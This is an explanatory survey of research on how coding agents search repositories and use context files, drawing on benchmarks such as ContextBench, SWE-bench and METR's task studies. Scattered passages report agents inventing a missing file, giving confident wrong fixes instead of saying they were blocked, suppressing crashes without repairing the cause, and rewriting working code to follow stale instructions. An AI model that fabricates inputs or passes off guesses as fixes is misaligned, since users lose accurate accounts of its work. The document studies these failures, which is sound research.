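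Few programming jobs divide up as well as this one. The old program defined the correct behaviour of the new one, and the tests contained more than a million language-independent checks. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and fixed their procedure when it went wrong. Above all, the agents didn't have to search for the relevant code, because every file had to be ported. To fix an ordinary bug, an agent first has to work out which of the 1,448 files matter.

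## Finding the right code in a repository

Coding agents spend about half of their time on a bug looking for it. Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, studied five models in two harnesses and found that the agents took an average of 18.5 turns, 48% of the whole run, before producing a first patch. A missed file is the simplest case of missing context, because the information is in the repository and would usually fit in the model's context window.

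### Four ways to search

The `reset_index` function in pandas, a Python library for data tables, once rejected a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) as its `names` argument, although the documentation allowed one. The accepted change edited one source file, `pandas/core/frame.py`. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for this file with two methods and two descriptions of the problem. One description was the developer's title, "DOC: DataFrame.reset_index names param can't be a tuple as docs state". The other was a full sentence written by a language model.

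The standard keyword method, BM25, scores each file by the words it shares with the report. Rare words count for more. In a repository of 1,000 files, a word that occurs in 5 of them narrows the search far more than one that occurs in 900. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and a match counts for less in a long file because long files contain more words of every kind. With the full sentence, BM25 ranked `frame.py` first. With the developer's title, it ranked the file eighth and put a documentation settings file first, because the words "DOC" and "docs" raised the scores of documentation files. BM25 also misses code that uses different words from the report.

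Embedding search compares meanings by using a model that turns each piece of code into a list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The search tool converts the report in the same way and returns the pieces of code with the closest lists. It ranked `frame.py` first for the developer's title but seventh for the full sentence, so changing only the wording reversed which method ranked the file higher. Embedding search can rank a file too low even when the report contains an exact name from it. It also tends to return tests, because they describe the same behaviour as the code they check. On Xue and colleagues' edited issue reports, its top result was a test file 59% of the time, against 34% for BM25.

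A map of the repository lists its symbols (functions, classes and other named parts) and records which ones call or import which. An agent can use it to look up every function that `reset_index` calls. If the check that rejects a tuple is in another file, the agent can find it this way even though the report never mentions that file. But the agent needs a name to start from, and a map made from the source text misses connections that exist only while the program runs, such as a call to a function whose name comes from a settings file.

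In agentic search, the model issues its own search commands and reads the results, as in the `kernS` example. For the pandas problem, it might start by searching for `def reset_index`. The model can use each result to correct its last guess, but each step takes time and tokens. A bad early guess can also persist. In Xue and colleagues' agent runs that found few of the needed files, the agent commonly settled on a wrong file early and kept editing it.

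### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the needed code that a search finds. Precision is the share of the code it returns that the task needs. Suppose a fix requires 4 functions and an agent reads 20, including 3 of those 4. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its precision is 3/20, or 15%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this example it is 25%. An agent could reach 100% recall by reading the whole repository, but its precision would be close to zero and the context would fill with the kind of near misses that lowered accuracy in Chroma's experiments. The scores also weight all needed functions equally, so a recall of 75% is of little use if the one missing function contains the bug.

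### The SWE-bench comparison of 2023

The first experiments on SWE-bench allowed only one search. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used BM25 keyword search to pick files based on the text of the issue, put as many as would fit into the prompt, and had the model write a patch. A second condition supplied the "oracle" files, the ones the real fix had changed. Claude 2, the best model in the initial tests, resolved 1.96% of the tasks with BM25 and 4.8% with the oracle files. It resolved 5.9% when given only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side.

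With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 returned all the oracle files in about 40% of the tasks and none of them in almost half. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased average recall from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Giving the model the oracle files more than doubled its score, but it still failed 95% of the tasks, so better search alone could not have made the models of 2023 useful.

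Agentic search allows more than one query, but at first it did not improve on simpler retrieval. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) reports that earlier agents answering questions about repositories often did worse than plain retrieval because they navigated badly. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), where agents had to fill in missing code from research projects, the pass rate was 41.7% with embedding search and 36.1% when the agent chose what to read. Later results mostly favour agents. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites a comparison, SWE-Explore, in which agents were better than classical retrieval at locating the lines to change. *CodeGrep* (2026) trained a model to search. The model scored above 0.8 on a combined measure of recall and precision in 43% of cases, compared with 7% each for BM25 and an embedding method, though its developers ran the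 test themselves.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (February 2026) is the most detailed measurement of how agents search. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and were chosen to favour those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched many scattered files.

Experienced programmers marked the code that each task required. They began with the accepted fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on, leaving out whatever seemed unnecessary. GPT-5 then received only the marked code and had several attempts, for example five, to write a fix. If one passed the tests, a second annotator removed anything redundant. If none did, two more annotators traced the code independently, and all three settled on a final version. The marked code averages about 4 files, 20 functions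 or classes, and 460 lines per task. On 82 tasks with two different working fixes, the code traced from the two fixes overlapped by 95%, so the marking depends little on which fix the annotators started from.

The experiments used a subset of 500 tasks and tested five harnesses with GPT-5. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model basic shell commands. Agentless uses embedding search, SWE-agent and OpenHands have special tools for moving through files, and Prometheus searches a graph of the repository. The experiments also tested three other models in mini-SWE-agent. Each pair of figures in the table gives recall, then precision, in percent. A block is a definition such as a function or a class.

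| Harness | Model | Files | Blocks | Lines | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 / 70.9 | 64.5 / 36.9 | 60.6 / 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 60.9 / 35.2 | 32.8 / 34.4 | 46.1 / 31.8 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 72.6 / 53.7 | 62.5 / 31.2 | 47.6 / 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 73.3 / 40.0 | 50.5 / 28.3 | 47.2 / 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 71.7 / 33.6 | 64.6 / 25.8 | 58.4 / 19.5 | 51.2 |
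| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 66.5 | 63.1 / 44.9 | 58.8 / 37.4 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 75.2 | 39.3 / 63.2 | 31.3 / 52.9 | 36.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 66.0 / 69.3 | 47.8 / 57.6 | 40.4 / 48.5 | 40.2 |

The elaborate harnesses did not consistently search better than the simple one. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the best F1 for files and blocks. Agentless had a higher F1 for lines, but that figure looks inconsistent with the rest. It exactly matches the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall in the table, whereas every other F1 is lower than that calculation would give, as can happen when F1 is averaged over individual tasks.

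The paper concludes that models consistently favour recall over precision. Its figures support this for GPT-5 and Claude, which found about 60% of the needed lines while most of the lines they read were unnecessary, but not for Gemini and Devstral, which had higher precision than recall at every level. GPT-5 took 6 steps of about 119 lines each, while Devstral took 22 steps of 12 lines each and cost twice as much per task. GPT-5 and Claude, which read more widely, also had the higher resolve rates, so reading some unnecessary code may be worthwhile.

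Better retrieval correlated with more resolved tasks only by some measures. The four models rank in the same order by file recall as by resolve rate. F1 matched resolve rate less closely, since Devstral had the highest block-level F1 of the four but resolved far fewer tasks than Claude or GPT-5. Among the harnesses, Prometheus resolved the most tasks but had the lowest precision. The resolve rate varied by 6 points between harnesses and by almost 17 between models, though better search is only one possible reason for the gap between models.

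Agents also failed to use some of the code they had found. Each agent had to list the code it considered essential before submitting its fix. ContextBench measured how much code each agent found but left unused, with 0 meaning no loss. GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude 0.20, while Gemini and Devstral scored about 0.43. A better search tool would not reduce this loss, because the model had already seen the code.

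### Embedding search against the command line

Companies often build embedding indexes because embedding search beats BM25 on benchmarks. Xue and colleagues found that much of this lead came from how the benchmarks set up BM25. They scored rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the needed files nearer the top. On the edited issue reports from SWE-bench Verified, embedding search led by 0.121 when both methods searched chunks of 1,000 characters. The lead shrank to 0.034 with whole files, which suit BM25 better. On raw descriptions of code changes, the remaining lead was larger, between 0.059 and 0.125.

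They then used a language model to predict, from each report, the identifiers, file names and error terms that the code might contain. Adding these words to the query raised BM25's score on the edited reports from 0.498 to 0.613. Embedding search scored 0.532 with the original query, and the added words helped it much less. An agent that chooses its own search terms may get a similar benefit, which would explain why simple text search works so well for agents.

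Xue and colleagues also compared the tools inside an agent. They gave the same Qwen model 96 tasks and counted how often it edited exactly the right set of files. The rate was 13.5% with an ordinary shell, 14.6% with embedding search, 16.7% with BM25, and 17.7% with a tool that chose between embedding search and BM25. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. On 30 tasks with an ordinary shell, the rate ranged from 3.3% for Gemma 4 31B to 30.0% for Kimi K3, so the choice of model seemed to matter more than the choice of tool. But Gemma edited at least one correct file in 73% of tasks, compared with 63% for Kimi. Gemma scored low because it also edited wrong files or left out correct ones. The researchers ran no tests, so the results don't show how many bugs the agents fixed.

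An earlier version of this experiment wrongly favoured the shell because the repository's history still contained the real fix, which the agent read in 8 of 30 runs. After the researchers removed the history and cut off network access, the shell's score fell from 33.3% to 13.3%. Other comparisons that leave the real fix accessible could overstate the performance of command-line search in the same way.

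The strongest result for a code index comes from *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at SuperAGI tested the company's own index in its SuperCoder harness, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks. The index combines embeddings, keywords and a graph of function calls. Switching it on raised the resolve rate from 41.9% to 50.4%. The OpenCode harness, which relies on text search, resolved 45.3%, a difference from SuperCoder with the index that was not statistically significant. Without the index, the first five files SuperCoder turned to included one it needed in only 44.3% of runs, compared with 75.3% for OpenCode. Some of the index's benefit may therefore come from making up for SuperCoder's otherwise weak search.

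Teams can combine search methods. Xue and colleagues got better rankings by merging the BM25 and embedding results than by using either alone, and *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) found that no single method was best at every kind of search.

### Resolve rates with the correct files given

In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three fixed-stage repair systems on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. They then gave each system the files and line numbers that the real fix changed, but not the new code.

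| System and model | Own search | Correct location given |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3 | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| KGCompass, DeepSeek-V3 | 29.3% | 43.0% |
| ExpeRepair, DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7% | 39.0% |
| Agentless, GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 36.3% |
| KGCompass, GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 42.0% |

The net gains were between 9% and 29% of the original failures. Premise 3 of the context claim, that supplying what is missing would turn most failures into successes, was therefore false for these systems when the missing information was the location. With the correct location, ExpeRepair solved 43 tasks it had previously failed but failed 24 it had previously solved. How the systems presented the information also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues put the correct locations into a common prompt format, all three systems reached 51%.

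However, a fix needs more context than the lines it edits. Zhao and colleagues gave Agentless the correct locations and ten attempts at each task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 51.0% of tasks. Adding related code and issue information collected by KGCompass raised this to 60.7%, while adding the same amount of meaningless filler left it at 51.0%. Some of the apparent reasoning failures in the table may therefore be due to missing context.

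A stronger model gained less from being told where to look. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested how well an agent using Gemini 3 Pro could repair crashes in the Linux kernel. The agent stopped 75.0% of the crashes without help and 69.4% when told which files the kernel developers had changed. The share of its fixes that were equivalent to the developers' own rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. The paper attributes this to the agent suppressing fewer crashes without repairing the cause once it knew the right files. Even then, more than four out of five of its fixes were not equivalent to the developers'.

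Tamoyan and colleagues built SHERLOC, which searches the repository first and then gives the agent the suspected lines, a probable cause and an idea for the fix. Across ten combinations of model and harness, this raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.4 points on average. In SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 44.7% to 54.0%. The larger Qwen3-Coder-480B stayed at 63.0% but used 66% fewer tokens on searching. MiniMax-M2.5 got worse by 4 to 5 points. When the researchers removed each part of the advice in turn, results fell most without the idea for the fix. Much of the gain therefore came from reasoning that SHERLOC had already done.

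In ARC-AGI-3, the stronger model gained more from better context. In these repository tests, the weaker models usually gained more, probably because the stronger ones already find most of the files they need. Even Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the newest models, so giving models the correct files may help even less now.

### Search depends on the model's judgement

A model can often guess where a bug is without searching the repository. Tamoyan and colleagues gave a Qwen model only the text of each issue, with all file paths removed and no access to the repository. On average, its first guess included 58% of the files that needed changing. The figure was 85% for scikit-learn, a widely used library, and 33% for the less common pylint. When the model also had search tools, with paths still removed from the issue, the average rose to 80%. A high retrieval score on a well-known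 project therefore partly measures what the model remembers from training.

The choice of model also affects searches that use the same tools. *SWE-Debate* (2025) reports that the SWE-agent harness ranked a correct file first in 57.3% of tasks with GPT-4o and 67.0% with DeepSeek-V3. The harness can help too, since DeepSeek-V3's figure rose to 81.7% with a different procedure in which several agents debated where the fault lay. Searching doesn't always require the best model. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad (2026) found that cheaper models achieved 78% to 94% of the best model's score for ranking a correct file in the top three, while using at least 84% fewer tokens.

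What an agent needs to find also depends on how it interprets the problem. The pandas report can mean that `reset_index` should accept a tuple or that the documentation should stop saying it does. The agent has to find the code that checks the argument and everything that relies on it if it chooses the first reading, but only the function's description if it chooses the second. An agent can therefore have low recall because it misread the report.

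## What happens when facts are supplied or withheld

Experiments on well-known repositories cannot fully separate what an agent finds from what its model remembers. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, avoided this problem by inventing software libraries whose rules no model could have learned. They supplied or withheld the facts each change required and measured how much the models got right. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of premise 3 of the context claim, that supplying what is missing would turn most failures into successes.

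### Context and memory as two sources of facts

A model can take a fact from its context or from its parametric memory. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable. For each edit, they count the required facts that neither one supplies, and call the result "coherence debt":

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts the edit requires, R is the set of facts in recent context, and K is the set of facts in the model's parametric memory. The formula counts the facts in C that are in neither R nor K.

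One of the invented libraries, Kestrix, is for Python. To move a program from its first version to its second, a programmer replaces `Schema` with `kestrix.Model`, replaces `strict = True` with `mode = 'strict'`, and creates objects with a new method called `spawn`. Suppose an edit requires these three facts and the Python syntax for defining a class. The agent has read about the first two changes, and the model learned the syntax in training. C has four members, R covers two of them and K covers one, so D = 1, and the agent will probably get the `spawn` call wrong. Reading one line about `spawn` would bring D to 0, but reading a Python tutorial would leave it at 1 because K already covers the syntax.

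A model can still misuse the facts it has, so D = 0 does not guarantee a correct edit. The formula also has no term for facts a model could work out from other facts.

### Invented libraries

The main experiment used four invented libraries, one each for Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript. Each task involved three files and 12 requirements that a program could check. In the version without facts, models from seven families received a description of the change but no files or tools. None of their 154 attempts met a single requirement.

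The researchers then put the library's change log and source files into the prompt and tested five of the model families. Of the 300 attempts, 213 (71%) met all 12 requirements and 299 met at least 9. In the one exception, the model wrote prose instead of files.

The rise from zero is large but unsurprising, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as a calibration. The other 87 attempts are more relevant to the dispute. Each missed at least one requirement even though the prompt contained every rule, so missing context cannot explain those results. The figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because success varied between model families and two of the five were represented by small open models.

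A further experiment measured how far a model's memory from training can replace reading. It used Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, whose second version changed many names and settings. Without files or tools, 32 of 36 attempts to update a program passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library and its parts without changing what they did, and 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24 tests. Remembering the real names therefore accounted for a net 29 tests. Models from seven families reached the same limit, which suggests that they had learned similar things about Pydantic.

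Memory can also interfere with a model's use of a fact that the experimenter supplies. When the researchers changed only five of Pydantic's names, the models used the new name correctly 30% of the time. With ten or more new names, they did so 18% of the time and often mixed old and new names in the same file. The formula counts a fact as covered once it is in the context, but here the models often relied on what they remembered instead.

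### Withholding some of the facts

To measure the damage from each missing fact, the researchers built tasks with eight independent groups of three Python files. The files in each group depended on one arbitrary whole number, stored in a separate file. Each group had four tests, for a total of 32. The researchers hid the tests from the agents because the tests contained the expected values.

| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
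|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

For each missing number, the agent failed exactly the four tests that depended on it and still did the rest of the work correctly. The result was the same whether the researchers deleted the file containing the number or replaced its contents with useless text of the same length.

Stronger models did no better when numbers were missing. With half of the numbers missing, Claude Opus, Fable and Sonnet and OpenAI's Codex each passed 50% of the tests, and the smaller Claude Haiku passed 53%. With all of the numbers missing, all five models scored zero. When all the numbers were available, Haiku and Opus both reached 100%, but Haiku processed 5.7 million input tokens and Opus about 460,000. Processing more input did not help Haiku recover missing numbers.

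Context was the only limit in this experiment, because supplying the numbers was the only change that raised the scores. But the design almost guaranteed that result. An agent can't deduce an arbitrary number, however well it reasons, and it needs little reasoning once it has the number. Missing facts in real software are often less arbitrary. An agent that doesn't know which units a function expects may be able to infer them from the code that calls it, and a stronger model will do this more often.

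A fifth invented library, Flareforge, shows on a small scale what happens when the facts are less arbitrary. Its design resembles a pattern common in Rust and Elm. When given no files, five model families usually met 3 of its 12 requirements by analogy, but they still missed the change specific to the library.

### Why distance did not matter

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether a fact becomes less useful when it is far from where the model needs it. They put a number in the prompt, followed it with irrelevant text, and ended with an instruction that required the number. An agent running Claude Sonnet solved all 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters, and none of the 24 when the number was absent. Two open models working without tools also succeeded every time, at distances up to 200,000 characters.

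This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that longer prompts make answers worse even when the model can recite all the evidence. The prompts were similar in length, since 128,000 characters of English are about 32,000 tokens and Du and colleagues' longest prompts had about 30,000, but the tasks were different. A model that has to use one number mainly needs to find it. The models Du and colleagues tested could still find the evidence in long prompts, but they were less accurate when they had to solve a problem with it.

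The effect also depends on the model. Performance fell most as inputs grew longer mainly in small open models, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did not decline on the simple sums, the task closest to using a single supplied number.

Finally, a test on which every model scores 100% cannot reveal a small decline, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that their results rule out only large effects. They therefore tried a harder version in which a Qwen model had to do arithmetic on the number. It succeeded 8% to 19% of the time, with no steady decline as the distance grew. Scores that low leave little room for a further fall, so this version is also weak evidence about distance. It is better evidence about reasoning, because the number was in the prompt every time and the same model had used it without error in the simpler task, but usually failed when one calculation was added.

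Both findings can be true, because a model can reliably find a fact in a long prompt and still reason less well with it than in a shorter one. Neither experiment covers facts removed by compaction. In a separate test, agents followed 16 rules without a lapse through as many as 96 unrelated tasks and about 140,000 tokens, but the rules stayed in the context window throughout.

### What agents do when a fact is missing

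An agent that lacks a fact can stop and ask for it, or it can guess. The researchers deleted all eight numbers and recorded what each agent did. The table shows in how many runs the agent said it could not proceed and in how many it made up the missing file.

| Model and harness | Runs | Said it was blocked | Made up the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 | 0 |
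| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the remaining runs, the agents went ahead without the numbers. GPT-5, for example, produced a confident but wrong change every time. The samples are small, but a separate set of 96 runs with Haiku gave nearly the same rate, 13.5%.

The four Claude models worked in the same harness and lacked the same facts, so the differences between them came from the models. A test score hides these differences, because an agent that asks for the number and one that invents it both get zero. But they matter a great deal to users. A user who knows the number can answer Opus's question in a few seconds, whereas if a model guesses silently, the user first has to discover that something is wrong. Part of the remedy for missing context is therefore to use a model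 that recognises when it lacks information.

### Outdated instructions

Supplying a wrong fact can do harm. Many projects keep instructions for agents in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. These files go out of date when the code changes.

Mohammadi and colleagues built a project in which a written standard and the existing code could disagree about ten practices. For example, one might use whole cents for money and the other decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions and scored 3,385 choices.

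| What the agent had | Choices of the better practice |
|---|---|
| A correct standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Good code but no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

An outdated standard was worse than none. The agents copied the good example only a third of the time when they had no standard, and never when the standard was outdated, even though the example was still available to them. The formula for D doesn't capture this failure, because it counts facts as present or absent and doesn't record which of two conflicting facts the agent should trust.

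Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested the same conflict with newer models, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex on 40 small Python projects. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

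Xu and Wu attribute this to training, which teaches models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a file cannot take control of them. A context file reaches the model as an instruction, while code reaches it as tool output. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code in a conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents already had the necessary facts, and Claude Code had already noticed the disagreement, but they needed to know which source the user trusted. Following the code is not always right, since a team may write down a new convention before it has converted the old code.

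Outdated instructions do less damage when the repository exposes the error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied three real outdated lines, using 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs. In the pyflow project, AGENTS.md told agents to run tests from a folder that had since moved. Agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the outdated line raised tool calls by a third, or roughly two per run. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the file, so the next agent would waste the same effort.

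### Context files in real repositories

If missing facts often caused failures, a good context file should raise an agent's resolve rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted the tasks once without a context file, once with a model-generated file, and once with the developers' own file.

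| Resolve rate | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the generated files lowered the resolve rate by about 2 points and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference of about 4 points between the two kinds of file is statistically significant. The weakest model gained the most from the developers' files, about 8 points, though the uncertainty on each figure is around 4 points. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where only generated files were available, the rate fell by half a point.

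Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents followed the instructions they received: they ran more tests, read more files, and used a tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the generated files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant code sooner.

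*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models, covering 17 tasks from three Python repositories and 288 scored runs. The agents received either no context file, the full file in every prompt, or topic pages they could open when needed.

| Share of runs passing all tests | No file | Full file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
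| GPT-5.5, Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Neither agent benefited measurably, but an experiment this small could easily miss a benefit. Khatri estimates that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard for a given agent that every run had the same outcome.

The study is more useful on near misses, in which an agent's change failed between one and four tests. Khatri concluded that these failures came from a lack of implementation skill, not from missing knowledge about the repository. In one task, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced an error into it. In another, the agent had to make Google's Firebase library renew login tokens in advance, but its change renewed them only after a request had failed. Khatri then reran two near-miss tasks with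 and without the context file, 36 runs in all, and adding the file never turned a failure into a success.

Claude passed the Firebase task in two of three runs without any context file, so it could work out what to do from the task description and the code. It is therefore unlikely that the agent failed because it didn't know the developers wanted tokens renewed in advance. Claude passed once with the full file and never with the topic pages. This is some support for Khatri's explanation, although it comes from one task and nine runs.

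Context files can still save time. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite a study of 124 code changes in which agents with an AGENTS.md file finished faster and produced fewer tokens. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs, which shows that such savings depend on the file's instructions.

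### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

Supplying facts raised scores from zero to nearly full marks in the invented libraries but barely changed them in real repositories, mainly because a context file mostly repeats what an agent can already find. If a fact is already in the code or in the model's memory, writing it down again leaves D unchanged. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation from the repositories, the generated files raised the resolve rate by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The gain was still small, probably because the agents could read the code.

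A second reason is that whoever writes a context file doesn't know which task comes next. Mohammadi and colleagues could supply exactly the right facts because each of their tasks had one prescribed solution. They point out that two correct fixes for the same bug may depend on different facts, so an experimenter who supplies everything in advance has already decided how to make the change. They don't claim that supplying facts this way would work for a vaguely described problem.

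Information about the specific task had a much larger effect than a general context file. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the issue reports in SWE-bench Lite as detailed specifications of the required behaviour. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's resolve rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the real fix and was told not to reveal the solution, but a precise specification may still include some of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have to do. Even so, both agents had evidently lacked information about what the user wanted. The gains equalled about a third of GPT-5.2's failures and a quarter of Qwen's, so premise 3 was false for both, at least for this kind of information.

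The tasks also differ in how much work remains once an agent knows the facts. An agent given the rules of the invented libraries only had to apply them, while an agent working in a real repository may know every relevant fact and still have to design a feature, as in the near misses that Khatri examined.

Mohammadi and colleagues reported that they could not extend their account to real software. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they scored each run by how many of an edited file's connected files the agent had recently read. Among the 122 runs they could analyse, this score distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Models may remember these well-known repositories and so need to read them less. The score may also be a poor measure of what an agent needs, because it relied on imports to identify connected files, and in the researchers' invented tasks imports captured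 only 40% of the real dependencies.

None of these experiments tested real repositories with context files that contain only what an agent could not find or infer. Khatri lists this as an open question. The closest study, by Shepard and Albrecht and cited by Mehtiyev and colleagues, repeatedly tested context files on artificial bugs and revised them. Agents with the revised files located relevant code better and resolved more tasks.

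## Knowledge gained by working on a project

Context files did little for agents in real repositories, mainly because they repeated what an agent could already find in the code. But an agent can't find information there that nobody wrote down. Suppose a program that takes card payments waits 30 seconds before it retries a failed payment. The team chose that delay on a phone call, after a bank had blocked them for retrying too quickly. An agent that has to speed up the checkout can find the line that sets the delay, but it can't learn about the bank by searching the repository. Teams know a lot of things like this, such as why they chose a design, what they tried first, and which changes their reviewers will refuse.

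METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses "context" in a wider sense than the text given to a model. The term covers whatever experienced employees use that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't know. A maintainer, who is responsible for a project's code, may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, find the right place quickly because they know the code, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix based on the organisation's priorities. An agent can make up for some of this by searching the code and its history, but the priorities may not be written down.

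### How a senior engineer starts a job

Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, describes what this knowledge is for in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026). Someone who asks an agent for a command-line calculator doesn't want a test suite, a crash reporter or usage tracking. But if they plan to release the calculator publicly, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, but a senior engineer is expected to know which applies without being told.

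Yang then imagines a very senior engineer whom a large company has just hired to lead a project lasting several years. This person doesn't start coding on the first day. They read code and documents, talk to people, watch how colleagues handle emergencies, and do a few small tasks.

According to Yang, a model could get the same knowledge in three ways. Someone could write it into the prompt and rely on a smart model to infer the rest, but they would have to start again for every project. They could instead tell the model how to gather the information itself, by talking to people as well as reading. Or the model could learn continually by doing projects, as an employee does. Even then, the pace of events would limit its learning, because it couldn't gain experience of releasing a feature until it had released one. Yang also points out that users may not want any of this. Most would be surprised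 if a coding agent asked about partner teams and the company's priorities for the next six months.

For these reasons, Yang expects the trend that METR has measured to break once tasks need more context than a harness can supply on the fly. METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This horizon has grown quickly for years. METR's paper suggests instead that a model able to handle month-long tasks might be able to learn its way into a project as new employees do, since they begin to be useful after about a month.

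Neither prediction has been tested, and METR's trend may be a poor test of them. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents. Models could keep improving on these tasks after they had stopped improving on companies' own tasks.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

To measure how much project knowledge helps people, METR took five recent issues from an internal repository, split one in two, and recorded how long the maintainers needed to fix them. It then paid skilled outside contractors to attempt the same issues. Maintainers scored the results as in a normal code review, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could merge as it was. The table shows the four issues with times for both groups.

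| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 93 min |
| 9, second part (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 88 min |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and half of their solutions were still worse. METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues. The models succeeded about as often as their time horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times as the task lengths, but much less often than predicted when it used the maintainers' times.

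A time horizon is therefore based on how long tasks take a capable person who is new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. If someone who knew the project worked 5 to 18 times faster, they would finish it in about 7 to 24 minutes. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified are instead for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR found that its contractors needed longer than those estimates on the easiest tasks.

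Multiplying by 5 or 18 may be misleading for longer jobs, however. The ratios in the table vary widely, but the extra time varies only between 64 and 93 minutes. This is what one would expect if a newcomer needed about 80 minutes to get oriented, whatever the job. On a job that takes a maintainer four hours, an extra 80 minutes would make the newcomer take only a third longer. Four issues are too few to establish this, and METR gives no contractor time for the one issue that took a maintainer about four hours. A longer job may also depend on more of the project's history, which would increase the time needed to get oriented.

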